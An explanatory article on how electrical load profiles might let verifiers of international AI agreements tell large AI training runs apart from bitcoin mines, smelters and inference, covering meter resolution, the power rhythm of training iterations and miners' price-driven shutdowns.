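# Telling AI Training from Bitcoin Mining and Heavy Industry by Electrical Load

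## What a load profile is and why a verifier would read one

A load profile is a record of a site's electrical demand over time. Utilities use load profiles to bill large customers and plan power lines. Researchers who study how governments could enforce limits on artificial intelligence have suggested that a government could also use them to look for secret AI training. Training, the computation that produces an AI model, can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months when the model is large, and those chips need a lot of electricity. But bitcoin mines, aluminium smelters and steelworks draw power on the same scale.

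Suppose three sites each draw 100 megawatts (MW), and their owners declare one as a bitcoin mine, one as an aluminium smelter and one as a data centre. An outsider has electrical measurements of all three but cannot enter them. The monthly totals are nearly useless for checking the declarations, because each site uses about 72,000 megawatt-hours in a 30-day month. Changes in demand within the month are more informative. A mine may switch off for an hour when electricity gets expensive, a smelter tends to run day and night at close to the same level, and a data centre training a model can swing up and down every second or so. If the owner of the declared mine has filled it with AI chips, those changes are about the only evidence of it in the electrical record.

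### What a meter records

A load profile shows a site's active power, the power it actually consumes. A site with an active power of 100 MW uses 100 megawatt-hours every hour. Utilities measure the site's total active power at the point of interconnection, where it joins the public grid, so a steelworks' furnace, cranes and office lights appear as one number.

How much detail a load profile shows depends on the meter's sampling rate and averaging window. The sampling rate is how often the meter reports; a grid instrument might give 30 readings a second. The averaging window is the period each reading averages over, so a billing meter with a 15-minute window gives four readings an hour and doesn't show changes within each quarter-hour.

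Averaging over 15 minutes hides fast swings almost completely. If a data centre alternates between 130 MW and 70 MW, spending half a second at each level, the highs and lows cancel and the meter reports 100 MW, as it would for a steady load. Even if the 15-minute window cuts a cycle in half, the part that doesn't cancel is at most 30 MW for half a second, which shifts the average by about 17 kW, or 0.02% of the load. A faster meter can also miss the swings unless it takes more than two readings per cycle. A meter that took one instantaneous reading per second would sample this load at the same point in every cycle and report a constant 130 MW or 70 MW, depending on when it started.

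A spectrum shows the size of the swings in the same record at each frequency. Anything that repeats regularly produces a spectral line, a narrow peak at its own frequency. The alternating data centre would produce a line at one cycle per second (1 hertz) and, because it switches abruptly, weaker ones at 3, 5 and 7 hertz. Irregular fluctuation spreads across all frequencies, so a steady rhythm stands out more in a longer recording. Spectral lines interest people who want to find training because training chips compute together and then wait for one another, often about once a second.

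### Who has proposed it, and with what doubts

Most of the interest comes from work on verification, which means checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping to it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods for catching unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres. Energy monitoring is one of five that a country could use with little or no access to the country it suspects. It could obtain grid data through espionage or use devices that measure activity on the grid. The paper proposes that an analyst use the energy reaching a data centre to estimate how many arithmetic operations its chips performed, then compare the result with the agreement's limit. It cites a precedent from economics, where researchers have compared China's reported growth with its energy use and suspected that the growth was exaggerated.

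Coarse load readings may catch only large violations, and detecting smaller sites or individual training runs would need more precise methods. A determined country could also hide a data centre by masking its power consumption, putting it inside a power plant, disguising it as another energy-hungry facility or splitting its work among several smaller sites.

The conversion from energy to AI computation also assumes that the energy goes into AI chips, which is what the verifier is trying to establish. The same arithmetic applied to a 100 MW bitcoin mine would imply an enormous training run, although mining chips can only mine.

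The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes power consumption monitoring among its ways of locating chips. The stated reasons are that electricity data is less sensitive than most intelligence, so countries can share it more readily, and that an in-person inspection should be straightforward once a facility is found to be using anomalously high power. This seems right for a warehouse that draws as much power as a factory, but monitoring helps less with a registered smelter that draws as much as a smelter normally does, because its consumption is not anomalous.

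Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect much less from the method. They list power grid analysis, alongside human intelligence and cyber operations, as a possible way to find undisclosed data centres. But they would not base a treaty on it, because they think it is too easy to hide AI chips among other computers or to build in secret. They would rather track the chips themselves, which come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants. They think searching for data centres may work if only sites with more than about 50,000 AI chips matter.

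They also considered whether an inspector could tell what known chips are doing from outside measures such as power consumption, and judged it "likely difficult". That judgment depends heavily on the adversary they assumed, a state willing to spend billions of dollars on an AI project and perhaps billions more on hiding it. They suggest that temporary access to the operator's code would improve the inspector's chances by providing correctly labelled examples to learn from.

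*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) instead puts the meters inside the data centre, with the operator's consent. Power meters belong to one of its six "layers" of verification. The operator declares which computations it ran, and trusted computers re-run samples to check the declarations. The meters give an independent estimate of the site's total computing, and the declared jobs have to add up to it. A shortfall means that the operator left some computing out of its declarations.

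This requires predicting how much power a given job should draw on a given cluster of chips when it runs as efficiently as possible. Baker and colleagues list that prediction as an open research problem, along with suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures for the servers. They expect the layer to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. The layer also can't help find undeclared sites, because it depends on the owner letting inspectors in.

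Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight sets of proposals and found that five included power consumption monitoring as a way to find hidden facilities. Baker and colleagues are not among the five; their meters fall under the monitoring of known sites. Koopmanschap and Barten write that a search of utility records would look for a high, continuous, flat load with little difference between day and night. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and bitcoin mines all fit that description. In their words, "load magnitude alone does not identify a facility as AI-specific". They also note that the method needs the utility's cooperation and cannot detect a site with its own generators. They think it can complement satellite images, since a building that looks ordinary from above may still draw a surprising amount of power.

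### The megawatts overlap

The Nvidia H100, a chip that the verification literature uses as a standard unit for counting computing power, draws 700 watts, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Including its share of the server, network equipment and cooling, each chip needs about 1.3 kilowatts, so the 100 MW data centre holds about 77,000 H100s. The H100 dates from 2022, and Nvidia's later chips draw more power each, so the same amount of power now supplies fewer chips.

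Bitcoin mines cover the same range. In *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) identified 137 mining sites in the United States and found the maximum demand of 101 of them, which totaled 10,275 MW, or just over 100 MW per site on average. The mines EIA identified can hold 10,000 to 20,000 machines each, and the largest have as many as 100,000. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) lists two recent models that draw 3,276 and 5,304 watts. A hundred thousand such machines would draw between 330 and 530 MW, a range that includes the 500 MW EIA reports for the biggest sites.

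Smaller AI sites have different neighbours. Koopmanschap and Barten use a rounder figure of about one kilowatt per chip and ask which customers draw a similar continuous load:

| AI chips (H100-equivalents) | Continuous draw | Customers with a similar load |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills and large hospital and university campuses |
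| 1,000 | about 1 MW | large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges |
| 100 | about 100 kW | mid-size businesses with refrigeration or round-the-clock operation, of which the US has millions |

They conclude that facilities of 10,000 chips or more are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, chiefly because satellites can see the cooling equipment. They cannot rule out that facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips could go undetected if operators actively conceal them. Such facilities would draw 10 to 100 MW, and the largest would draw about as much as an average American bitcoin mine.

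A verifier cannot count on having a complete register of bitcoin mines that it could use to rule sites out. EIA compiled its list of 137 sites from trade publications, company reports, news articles, internet searches and letters that mining firms had sent to members of Congress, and it had both location and capacity for only 52 of them. It explained that mines range from single workstations to huge data centres, that they move in search of cheap power, and that their operators often publish little about their consumption. Some also bypass the utility, such as a mine in Pennsylvania that takes its power directly from the nuclear plant next door. EIA obtained emergency clearance for a mandatory monthly survey in January 2024 but later discontinued it. More than two years afterwards, the Congressional Research Service was still working from the same 137 sites. EIA did not have load profiles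 to search, so its experience doesn't show whether they could have identified the mines.

A site's history doesn't settle its current use either. Two of the mines in EIA's account, each able to draw up to 500 MW, stand on the grounds of a former aluminium smelter in Rockdale, Texas. Riot Platforms' *Riot Announces Fee Simple Acquisition of Land and First Data Center Lease* (2026) says the company's Rockdale site has a 700 MW grid connection, all of which Riot intends to convert for data-centre tenants. The first tenant, the chip designer AMD, starts with 25 MW. *Foley Represents Riot Platforms on $9.1B AI Data Center Lease*, from Riot's law firm, announces a 20-year lease of a further 191 MW of computing capacity to "a leading frontier AI lab". Hundreds of megawatts have been available in Rockdale throughout the move from smelting to bitcoin mining and now towards AI.

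Total demand therefore cannot separate these loads, so a verifier has to look at how demand changes over time. Koopmanschap and Barten's search would look for a flat line of hourly averages, but a training run, a mine and a smelter can all produce one. Any differences between them lie either in rarer events, such as a mine's response to prices, or in changes that last seconds or less.

### Telling training from industry, and training from other AI work

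Verifiers use load profiles to answer two different questions, and people often cite evidence on one as evidence on the other. When searching a grid for undeclared sites, verifiers want to distinguish AI training from loads unrelated to AI. When monitoring a known data centre, they want to distinguish training from other AI work, especially inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. An agreement could easily forbid large training runs but permit inference, in which case having tens of thousands of AI chips would not in itself be a violation.

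*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports experimental evidence that a passive power meter, placed outside the chips, can detect synchronous training (in which the chips work in step) hidden in a workload that the operator has declared as inference. This is more hopeful than Scher and Thiergart's judgement two years earlier, but the problem is narrower, because the site is already known to be a data centre and the detector only has to tell training from inference. A high score on that task does not guarantee that the detector could rule out an arc furnace or a hall full of mining machines.

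A grid operator might also separate data centres from smelters quite reliably by a feature that training and inference share, and still be unable to tell which of the two was running. The available measurements differ as well. An inspector with the site operator's consent can put a meter next to the servers, while an outsider can only measure the signal at the point of interconnection, which combines the servers with cooling plant, batteries and every other load on the site. At Rockdale, while the conversion lasts, the same 700 MW connection could supply both mining machines and an AI tenant's chips, with the tenant free to train, run inference or do both.

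## How a large training run makes its power demand rise and fall

Training repeats a short cycle of computation, called an iteration, for days, weeks or months. The chips draw close to their maximum power for part of each iteration and much less for the rest. They all reach the low-power part at almost the same moment, so the whole cluster's demand drops.

### One iteration, step by step

A model contains billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and every iteration adjusts them slightly. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, set out the steps in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*:

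1. In the forward pass, each chip runs its own portion of a small batch of training data through the model and produces predictions.
2. In the backward pass, it works out the gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would affect the error in those predictions.
3. In the gradient exchange, the chips combine their gradients over the network, usually through an "all-reduce", an operation that leaves every chip holding the same total or average.
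4. In the optimizer update, each chip uses the combined gradients to adjust its parameters, and the next iteration begins.

The forward and backward passes keep a chip's arithmetic circuits busy, so it draws close to its thermal design power, which is roughly the most it can draw continuously (700 watts for an H100). During the gradient exchange those circuits do little work, and power can fall close to the idle level. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) puts that level at about 100 watts. The optimizer update is arithmetic again, but the power models described below have only a high and a low level, so they don't represent it separately.

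Power falls because computation stops, so a chip that still has something to compute while its gradients are being sent stays at high power. Operators try to arrange this because idle chips are expensive. Choukse and colleagues report that overlapping computation and communication shortens the idle time, but that most jobs keep a significant synchronisation step at the end of each iteration. The depth and length of the dip therefore depend on how well the training software overlaps the two, and two runs on identical hardware can have quite different load profiles.

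### Why thousands of chips move together

The all-reduce can't finish until the slowest chip has contributed its gradients, and no chip can start the next iteration without the result, so all the chips must synchronize once per iteration. Some training methods avoid this by letting chips update the model at different times, but Choukse and colleagues cite work showing that these methods can reduce accuracy and make training less reliable. They still urge developers to explore less synchronous training because it would strain the grid less. If developers succeed, a run's power demand will have a weaker rhythm, even if no one is trying to hide it.

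A cluster's power demand swings far more when its chips switch together than when they switch independently. Suppose the 77,000 H100s in the 100 MW data centre of the previous section each spend half their time at 700 watts and half at 100. Each chip is then always 300 watts above or below its own average. If all the chips switch together, these deviations add directly, so the swing is proportional to the number of chips and reaches 23 MW either side of the cluster's average. If the chips switch independently, most of the deviations cancel. The variances add instead, so the typical deviation of the total is proportional to the square root of the number of chips. Here it is 300 watts times √77,000, or about 83 kilowatts.

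Electricity grids have always relied on loads switching on and off at different moments. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with air conditioners. A heatwave makes millions of them run harder on the same afternoon, but their compressors don't switch in unison, so total demand stays smooth from second to second. In a training run, the chips raise and lower their power draw together, so total demand rises and falls with them.

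The chips don't run in perfect lockstep. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) describe a 150 MW Meta site with about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, and found that power peaks on different chips and racks differ by milliseconds even in synchronous training. Offsets this small can weaken fast ripples, but they barely affect a training cycle that takes a second. For illustration, if the chips were spread by about 5 milliseconds, a 20 Hz swing would lose about 18% of its size, while a 0.9 Hz swing would lose less than 0.1%.

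### Ko and Zhu's model of the cycle

Researchers who study these loads usually have no access to a training site, so they generate artificial load profiles. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) gives a widely used method, and the detector in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* is built on it. Each simulated iteration has a high-power compute phase followed by a low-power communication phase. The method picks a typical iteration length at random for each run, then varies the length of each iteration and the power level of each phase around their typical values. Ko and Zhu also give a version for fine-tuning, which adapts an already trained model using a smaller dataset.

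| Quantity | Large training run | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence | 0.5 to 1.5 Hz | 0.3 to 0.7 Hz |
| Random variation in iteration length (standard deviation) | about 10% | about 10% |
| Share of the iteration at high power | 55 to 80% | 70 to 90% |
| Average drop in power in the low phase | 30% | 80% |
| Variation in each phase's level (standard deviation, share of peak) | 5% | 3% |

Ko and Zhu had no measurements from the newest data centres, so they assembled these values from several sources. The phase lengths and the 30% drop come from studies that profiled GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual type of AI chip) in use. The cadence band comes from grid reports that had linked AI data centres to oscillations near 1 Hz, so it is centred on a frequency grid operators had already noticed. A run with a ten-second iteration would fall outside the band.

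The 10% variation in iteration length is even less certain, because it comes from figures on how much GPU utilisation varies, not from timings of iterations. It strongly affects the spectrum, because random timing errors accumulate, so the cycle drifts out of phase and its spectral line broadens into a hump. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* gives the width as about 2πσ²f, where σ is the variation and f is the cadence. With 10% variation, a 0.9 Hz line is about 0.06 Hz wide however long the recording lasts. With 1% variation, it would be a hundred times narrower and much easier to pick out.

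### What engineers have measured

Choukse and colleagues recorded power on racks of H100 servers during a large production job. Power rose and fell with the compute and communication phases, and most of the energy in the fluctuations lay between 0.2 and 3 Hz. They write that, depending on the scale of the job, power can dip anywhere from once every tens of seconds to once a second or more often, and that in extreme cases the swings reach tens of megawatts within a single data centre.

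*EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the same trace to test a battery system and found that the recording's largest dips came about 22 seconds apart, which puts a prominent peak near 0.045 Hz in the frequency spectrum. That is a tenth of the lowest cadence in Ko and Zhu's model. The dips could be very long iterations, or something that happens once every several iterations. A search only around 1 Hz would miss this rhythm, the strongest in the best-known public recording of a training run.

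There are fewer such recordings than the number of papers suggests. *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (Yan, Joswig-Jones and colleagues, 2026) reproduces Choukse and colleagues' trace of a large training job alternating between two power levels. Chaudhary and colleagues take their H100 parameters partly from the same source. When these papers agree about the shape of the load, it is mostly because they rely on the same measurement.

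Estimates of the cycle's frequency vary more widely. Chaudhary and colleagues work with iterations of one to ten seconds, or 0.1 to 1 Hz. Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, cite a range of 0.05 to 1 Hz. A Virginia utility's grid recordings, covered in a later section, show a cycle near 0.40 Hz. Chaudhary and colleagues point out that an operator can change the length of an iteration without changing the hardware, either by changing the batch size or by accumulating gradients over several batches before exchanging them. They propose this as a way to avoid frequencies at which the grid resonates. It would work equally well for avoiding a frequency that a verifier was watching.

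Meta's engineers found that their normal power monitoring was too slow to use for controlling the swings. Each rack's power supply reports a one-second average, which the monitoring system logs every few seconds. Averaging over one second shrinks a 0.9 Hz swing to about 11% of its true size.

### From the chip to the site meter

Jensen and colleagues describe a near-instantaneous 80% drop in an H100's power draw during communication. In their example, a 50,000-chip job draws 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating. The first figure is 50,000 times 700 watts, and the second is a fifth of that. The example leaves out all other power use on the site.

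Much of the equipment other than the GPUs draws nearly constant power during an iteration. Choukse and colleagues attribute more than half of a GB200 server's provisioned power to its GPUs, and Ardestani and colleagues attribute more than 70% of the rack's to them. According to Krajacic and colleagues, servers account for 60 to 90% of a data centre's consumption. Together, these shares imply that an 80% drop in GPU power would cut the site's demand by between a quarter and a half, if nothing else changes. The previous section's figures give a similar result. An H100 accounts for 700 of the roughly 1,300 watts that the site needs per chip, so an 80% drop in its power, or 560 watts, would cut the site's demand by about 43%.

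Cooling is the largest of the steadier loads. Yan and colleagues treat it as a slowly varying load added to the swing, and Chaudhary and colleagues place its changes below 0.1 Hz. *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor* (2025) also separates steady load from the swing when it builds an artificial site profile from a measured GPU trace. The chip's power swings fully between idle and peak, while the site keeps a baseline load that remains after training ends.

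Several effects make the dip shallower than a drop from full power to idle. Chaudhary and colleagues list three that weaken the spectral line: chips draw more than their idle power while communicating, irregular timing spreads the energy over nearby frequencies, and power smoothing rounds off the transitions. They use the full drop in their own calculations to get an upper limit on the force that a cluster can exert on the grid. Losses in the power supplies make the change larger at the meter than at the chips. If 90% of the power entering the site reaches the chips, a 600-watt change at the chip appears as a 667-watt change at the meter.

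This explains why published depths range from 30% to 90% without any of them necessarily being wrong. Krajacic and colleagues use a square wave between 50% and 100% of rated load, and cite a report of swings between 10% and 100%. A 90% drop at the point of interconnection would require a site with almost nothing running except the chips. The 30% in Ko and Zhu's model is a cautious figure for a verifier, since a detector that works on a shallow dip should do better on a deep one. But it is an assumption, and Choukse and colleagues' recording doesn't show whether it is accurate, because they measured at the racks, which leaves out cooling and the site's other loads.

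The electrical equipment also slows the swing. A GPU can change its power within microseconds, but a server's power supply holds its input current for one or two cycles of the alternating-current supply, each 17 milliseconds long on a 60 Hz grid. As a result, changes across a whole site take at least about 50 milliseconds, according to the preprint *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026), which takes the figure from an industry task force. Choukse and colleagues say a chip can also spike above its rated power for up to 50 milliseconds, but the power supplies should mostly keep these spikes from reaching the grid.

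A 50-millisecond ramp in the power supplies acts roughly like a 50-millisecond moving average. It reduces a 0.9 Hz swing by 0.3% and a 5 Hz swing by about 10%, and it removes nearly all of a 20 Hz swing. The power supplies therefore leave a one-second cycle almost unchanged but smooth out most of the variation within each phase.

### A worked example: 100 MW of accelerators

For example, the chips in a training run might together draw 100 MW while computing and 70 MW while communicating, with iterations repeating at 0.9 Hz and computing taking up 65% of each one. These values are within Ko and Zhu's ranges. Each iteration lasts 1.11 seconds, with 0.72 seconds of computing and 0.39 seconds of communication. The average demand is 0.65 × 100 + 0.35 × 70 = 89.5 MW. If demand takes 50 milliseconds to drop from 100 MW to 70 MW, it falls at 600 MW per second.

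The strength of the spectral line at the cadence itself, the fundamental, follows from the standard Fourier series for a two-level wave, which Chaudhary and colleagues and Krajacic and colleagues both use:

amplitude = (2A/π) · sin(πρ)

Here A is the difference between the two power levels and ρ is the share of the iteration spent at the higher one. With A = 30 MW and ρ = 0.65, the amplitude is about 17 MW, so the recording contains a smooth 0.9 Hz wave that ranges from 17 MW below the average to 17 MW above it. This 34 MW range is slightly more than the real swing of 30 MW because the weaker lines at higher frequencies partly cancel the wave's peaks and flatten the top.

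Those weaker lines are at whole multiples of the cadence. The line at n times the cadence has the same formula, with |sin(nπρ)|/n in place of sin(πρ).

| Frequency | Amplitude |
|---|---|
| 0.9 Hz | 17.0 MW |
| 1.8 Hz | 7.7 MW |
| 2.7 Hz | 1.0 MW |
| 3.6 Hz | 4.5 MW |
| 4.5 Hz | 2.7 MW |

The 1 Hz load in the previous section had spectral lines only at odd multiples of its frequency because it spent equal time at each power level. Here the compute phase is longer, so lines also appear at even multiples. The line at three times the cadence nearly vanishes by coincidence. The fundamental contains about 70% of the variance.

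The size of the fundamental depends more on how far power drops than on how long each phase lasts. Across Ko and Zhu's range, computing for 55% of each iteration gives about 19 MW, and computing for 80% gives about 11 MW. Chaudhary and colleagues add that some mixture-of-experts models, which route each piece of text to only a few of their many sub-networks, can spend more than half of each iteration communicating. A run that computed for 35% of the time would have the same 17 MW fundamental as one that computed for 65%, though its average power would be lower, at 80.5 MW. But if the chips' power dropped by 80% instead of 30%, the fundamental would be about 45 MW.

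The example counts only the accelerators. Cooling, networking and lighting raise the site's average power demand without changing the amplitude. They also add their own fluctuations, which the line has to stand out from.

### Checkpoints, starts and crashes

Slower, larger changes in power interrupt this regular cycle. During a checkpoint, the run stores its parameters and often other data it needs to resume. The chips meanwhile have little to compute, and Choukse and colleagues say that chip power can drop much as it does in the communication phase. If the power of the example's 100 MW of accelerators fell by 80%, the figure Jensen and colleagues give for an H100, the drop would be 80 MW, compared with 30 MW in an ordinary iteration.

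A job's chips go from idle to full power when it starts and return to idle when it ends. A crash at first causes the same drop in demand as a job ending. Because no chip can proceed without the others, one failure can stop the whole job, and demand stays low until the software has reloaded the last checkpoint and restarted the job. Bashir and colleagues put the rate of change in demand at tens to hundreds of megawatts per second when thousands of chips start a job, enter or leave a checkpoint, or recover from a fault.

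How often this happens is less clear. Jensen and colleagues say that checkpoints, restarts, faults and stalled communication cause large steps every few minutes, often unpredictably, but they don't count the causes separately. Separate counts would be useful because an operator who saves every ten minutes adds a second regular cycle to the load profile, 500 or more times slower than the cadence in the worked example, while crashes add steps at irregular times.

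These steps last longer than the dips between iterations, so slower meters are more likely to record them. They are also less distinctive, because any big load can trip or shut down. Bashir and colleagues quote an official at Texas RE, the reliability body for the Texas grid, who compared AI data centres to steel mills because of their "very fast, very large ramps".

### Why the cadence drifts

Iteration time varies during a run. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* collects evidence on the causes from studies of real clusters. A slow chip, or straggler, delays every iteration, and in one production cluster such slowdowns lasted for the whole job. Busy processors, overheating chips and congested network links cut throughput by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. Temperature changes over a day alter throughput by another 1 or 2%.

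The last figure comes from Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models, which were trained on an older generation of chips. Engineers have since published more direct evidence on power, including Choukse and colleagues' rack recordings and Ardestani and colleagues' measurements at the GB200 site, but neither replaces the figure for daily drift.

In the worked example, a 1 or 2% change moves the line by 0.009 to 0.018 Hz. If iterations vary by 10%, that shift is too small to see in a line 0.06 Hz wide. A 20% loss of throughput moves the line from 0.9 to 0.72 Hz, so an analyst watching only 0.9 Hz would miss it. To simulate such drift, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* adds a random wander to Ko and Zhu's model. The cadence strays from its original value and tends to return, with a memory of about 50 iterations. Chaudhary and colleagues treat the iteration time as stable over a run.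 That is probably good enough for estimating the force on a grid, but a detector that looks for a narrow peak is much more sensitive to drift.

A straggler changes the size of the swing as well as its timing. Ardestani and colleagues note that slowing one GPU also lowers the power of all the others, because they wait longer. If one chip stretches each iteration of the worked example to 1.39 seconds while the rest still compute for 0.72 seconds, the compute share falls to 52% and average demand to about 86 MW. The fundamental grows from 17 to 19 MW, however, so a less efficient run can be easier to see.

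### The faster ripple inside the compute phase

Some papers also report a faster fluctuation, between 5 and 30 Hz, during the compute phase. Krajacic and colleagues mention it, citing another study, but filter it out because they study slower oscillations. It could in principle be a second sign of training, but the 50-millisecond limit and the misalignment between chips both weaken it before it reaches the site meter, especially near 30 Hz.

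Fast oscillations near a data centre may also be unrelated to its computations. Cheerla describes a Meta facility where the power supplies interacted with the building's electrical network and produced oscillations at 49 and 71 Hz. Power supplies of a similar design could do the same in a data centre that serves web pages.

### Inference and crowds of small jobs

When a trained model answers users, which is called inference, no step forces the whole site to wait. Operators usually run many copies of the model, and each copy handles its own requests. Krajacic and colleagues note that the groups of servers working in step are smaller, so the power swings are smaller too. Bashir and colleagues describe the power demand of inference sites over longer periods as smooth and tied to users' daily habits.

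Each inference replica has a rhythm because it produces text one step at a time. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* explains that this rhythm doesn't produce a sharp line in the power spectrum because serving software adds and removes requests at every step, which keeps changing the amount of work per step and spreads the power fluctuation across a broad band. Prompts also arrive at random, and reading each one causes a short burst of higher power. In the frequency range searched, the paper's artificial inference load has more total fluctuation than training, but the contrast between its spectral peak and the surroundings is about ten times lower.

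The paper models the inference load rather than measuring it, and deliberately sets the fluctuations high to make detection harder. It also treats all the inference as a single instance. The main fluctuation has a typical size of 40% of peak power, or 40 MW for a 100 MW load. If the same load consisted of 1,000 independent replicas, the square-root rule would reduce that to about 1.3 MW. Real inference could therefore fluctuate considerably less than the modeled version, but confirming this would take measurements from a large serving site.

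Many small training jobs don't produce a strong line together, for a related reason. If the 100 MW of the worked example were divided among 100 separate jobs of 1 MW, each would have a fundamental of only 0.17 MW. If they all had the same cadence but started at random moments, their combined fundamental would typically be about 1.7 MW, a tenth of the single run's 17 MW. With different cadences, there would be no common line, only a hundred small ones scattered over the band. A large job still produces a strong line when small jobs run alongside it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* models a site where one run uses 90% of the peak power and eight smaller jobs share the rest, adding faint lines of their own in the background.

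Inference's power demand could become periodic if an operator removed the randomness. A company running a model over a large archive of documents can use batches of constant size, so every step takes nearly the same time. If a scheduler also starts each batch on all replicas at once and waits for the slowest to finish, it recreates the barrier that keeps training in step. A test that sends the same requests to every replica on a timer could have a similar effect. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and then learns from their scores, could alternate between long stretches that resemble inference and shorter ones of synchronised training.

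## How a bitcoin mine draws power

A bitcoin mine holds thousands of computers that work separately, so its demand doesn't rise and fall every second as a training run's does. Demand stays nearly constant until the operator intervenes, usually by switching off most of the site because it has become unprofitable to run.

### Why the line is flat

A mining machine takes a batch of recent transactions, adds an arbitrary number and computes a hash, a string of digits that depends entirely on the input but looks random. If the hash falls below a target that the bitcoin network sets, the miner collects new bitcoin and transaction fees. If not, the machine changes the number and tries again, trillions of times a second. A failed attempt gives no information about the next one, so the machine has no intermediate results to save or exchange. Its chips repeat the same operation continuously and draw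 almost constant power.

Mining companies typically join a pool, which combines its members' computing power and divides the income. Each member's reward depends on the hashing power it contributes, according to *An Econometric Analysis of Large Flexible Cryptocurrency-mining Consumers in Electricity Markets* (Majumder, Aravena and Xie, 2024). A machine contacts the pool only to fetch work and report results, and it keeps hashing while it does so. If a machine breaks down, the site loses that machine's income and the others keep running, whereas one failed chip can stop an entire AI training job.

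A mine with 100 MW of machines has about 28,600 of them if each draws 3.5 kilowatts. If each machine's power varies randomly by 5%, or 175 watts, independently of the rest, then by the square-root rule from the previous section the total varies by 175 watts × √28,600, or about 30 kilowatts. That is 0.03% of the load, spread over many frequencies. The training run in the worked example also had 100 MW of chips, and its spectral line was 17 MW, more than 500 times larger.

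The 5% is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic, not a measurement. Getting it wrong would do little harm, since doubling it only raises the total to 60 kilowatts. The assumption of independence matters far more, as the general formula shows:

site variation = Nσ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

Here N is the number of machines, σ is each machine's variation and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. With no correlation, the formula gives 30 kilowatts. A correlation of 0.01, too weak to notice when comparing two machines, gives about 500 kilowatts, and perfect correlation gives 5 MW.

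Several things could make the machines' power draw change together. Firmware sets each machine's clock speed and voltage, so an operator who sends a new setting to the whole fleet changes every machine's power at once. A pool outage or a broken internet connection can leave the whole site without work, unless the machines switch to a backup pool. Machines in the same building share cooling equipment, so a cooling failure can force them all to shut down. After any site-wide stop, thousands of machines go through the same start-up sequence together. A dip in grid voltage can also disconnect many machines at once (covered in a later section).

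Hot weather also affects every machine, but over hours. Majumder and colleagues found that Texas mines drew slightly more power on warmer nights (10 pm to 6 am), which they attribute to cooling. During the day the relationship reversed, with a correlation of −0.40 in summer, because operators shut down on hot afternoons.

There is no obvious reason for any of these causes to repeat about once a second. They would add steps and slow drift to the load profile, so a mine whose machines are not fully independent should still lack a spectral line near 1 Hz. Confirming this would take fast measurements at a mine's grid connection, but the Texas studies use hourly averages.

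Hourly averages show that operators' decisions affect mining demand far more than random variation between machines does. Majumder and colleagues studied mining demand in one zone of the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which serves most of the state. Over several months of 2022, hourly demand averaged 371 MW with a standard deviation of 71 MW. If each machine's draw had varied independently by 5%, the standard deviation would have been only about 57 kilowatts. The distribution had a skewness of −3.57, meaning that demand usually stayed near the top of its range and occasionally fell a long way. Some of the spread comes from new capacity added during the period, and the data include a little demand from other businesses.

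### What makes an operator switch off

A mine that shuts down loses only the income from the time it is off, so its operator can decide whether to run by comparing that income with the cost of electricity. Miners measure income by hashprice, the expected revenue per day from each trillion hashes per second. Suppose a 3.5-kilowatt machine computes 100 trillion hashes per second. At a hashprice of $0.15, it earns $15 a day and uses 84 kilowatt-hours, so it loses money once electricity costs more than about $179 per megawatt-hour. At a hashprice of $0.05, the break-even price falls to about $60. A newer machine that computes twice as many hashes on the same power breaks even at twice the electricity price, so an operator with a mixed fleet would shut down the older machines first.

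Majumder (2026), in *Hashprice moderates the electricity demand response of Bitcoin miners*, found this pattern in hourly demand from three ERCOT zones in 2021 and 2022. The data cover what ERCOT calls large flexible loads, which are mostly mines. The category includes sites with an expected peak of 75 MW or more, according to EIA's *Data centers and cryptocurrency mining in Texas drive strong power demand growth* (2024). Demand stayed near capacity while power was cheap and began to fall above a threshold price, which was higher when hashprice was higher. Above that threshold, a 10% rise in the electricity price cut demand by about 5% when hashprice was at its 25th percentile, by 3% at the median, and hardly at all at the 75th percentile.

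The earlier study by Majumder and colleagues found no link between mines' daily consumption and an index of bitcoin's recent price movements. The two results are compatible because hashprice also depends on how many other miners compete for the same reward, and it affects demand mainly by changing the electricity price at which machines stop being worth running.

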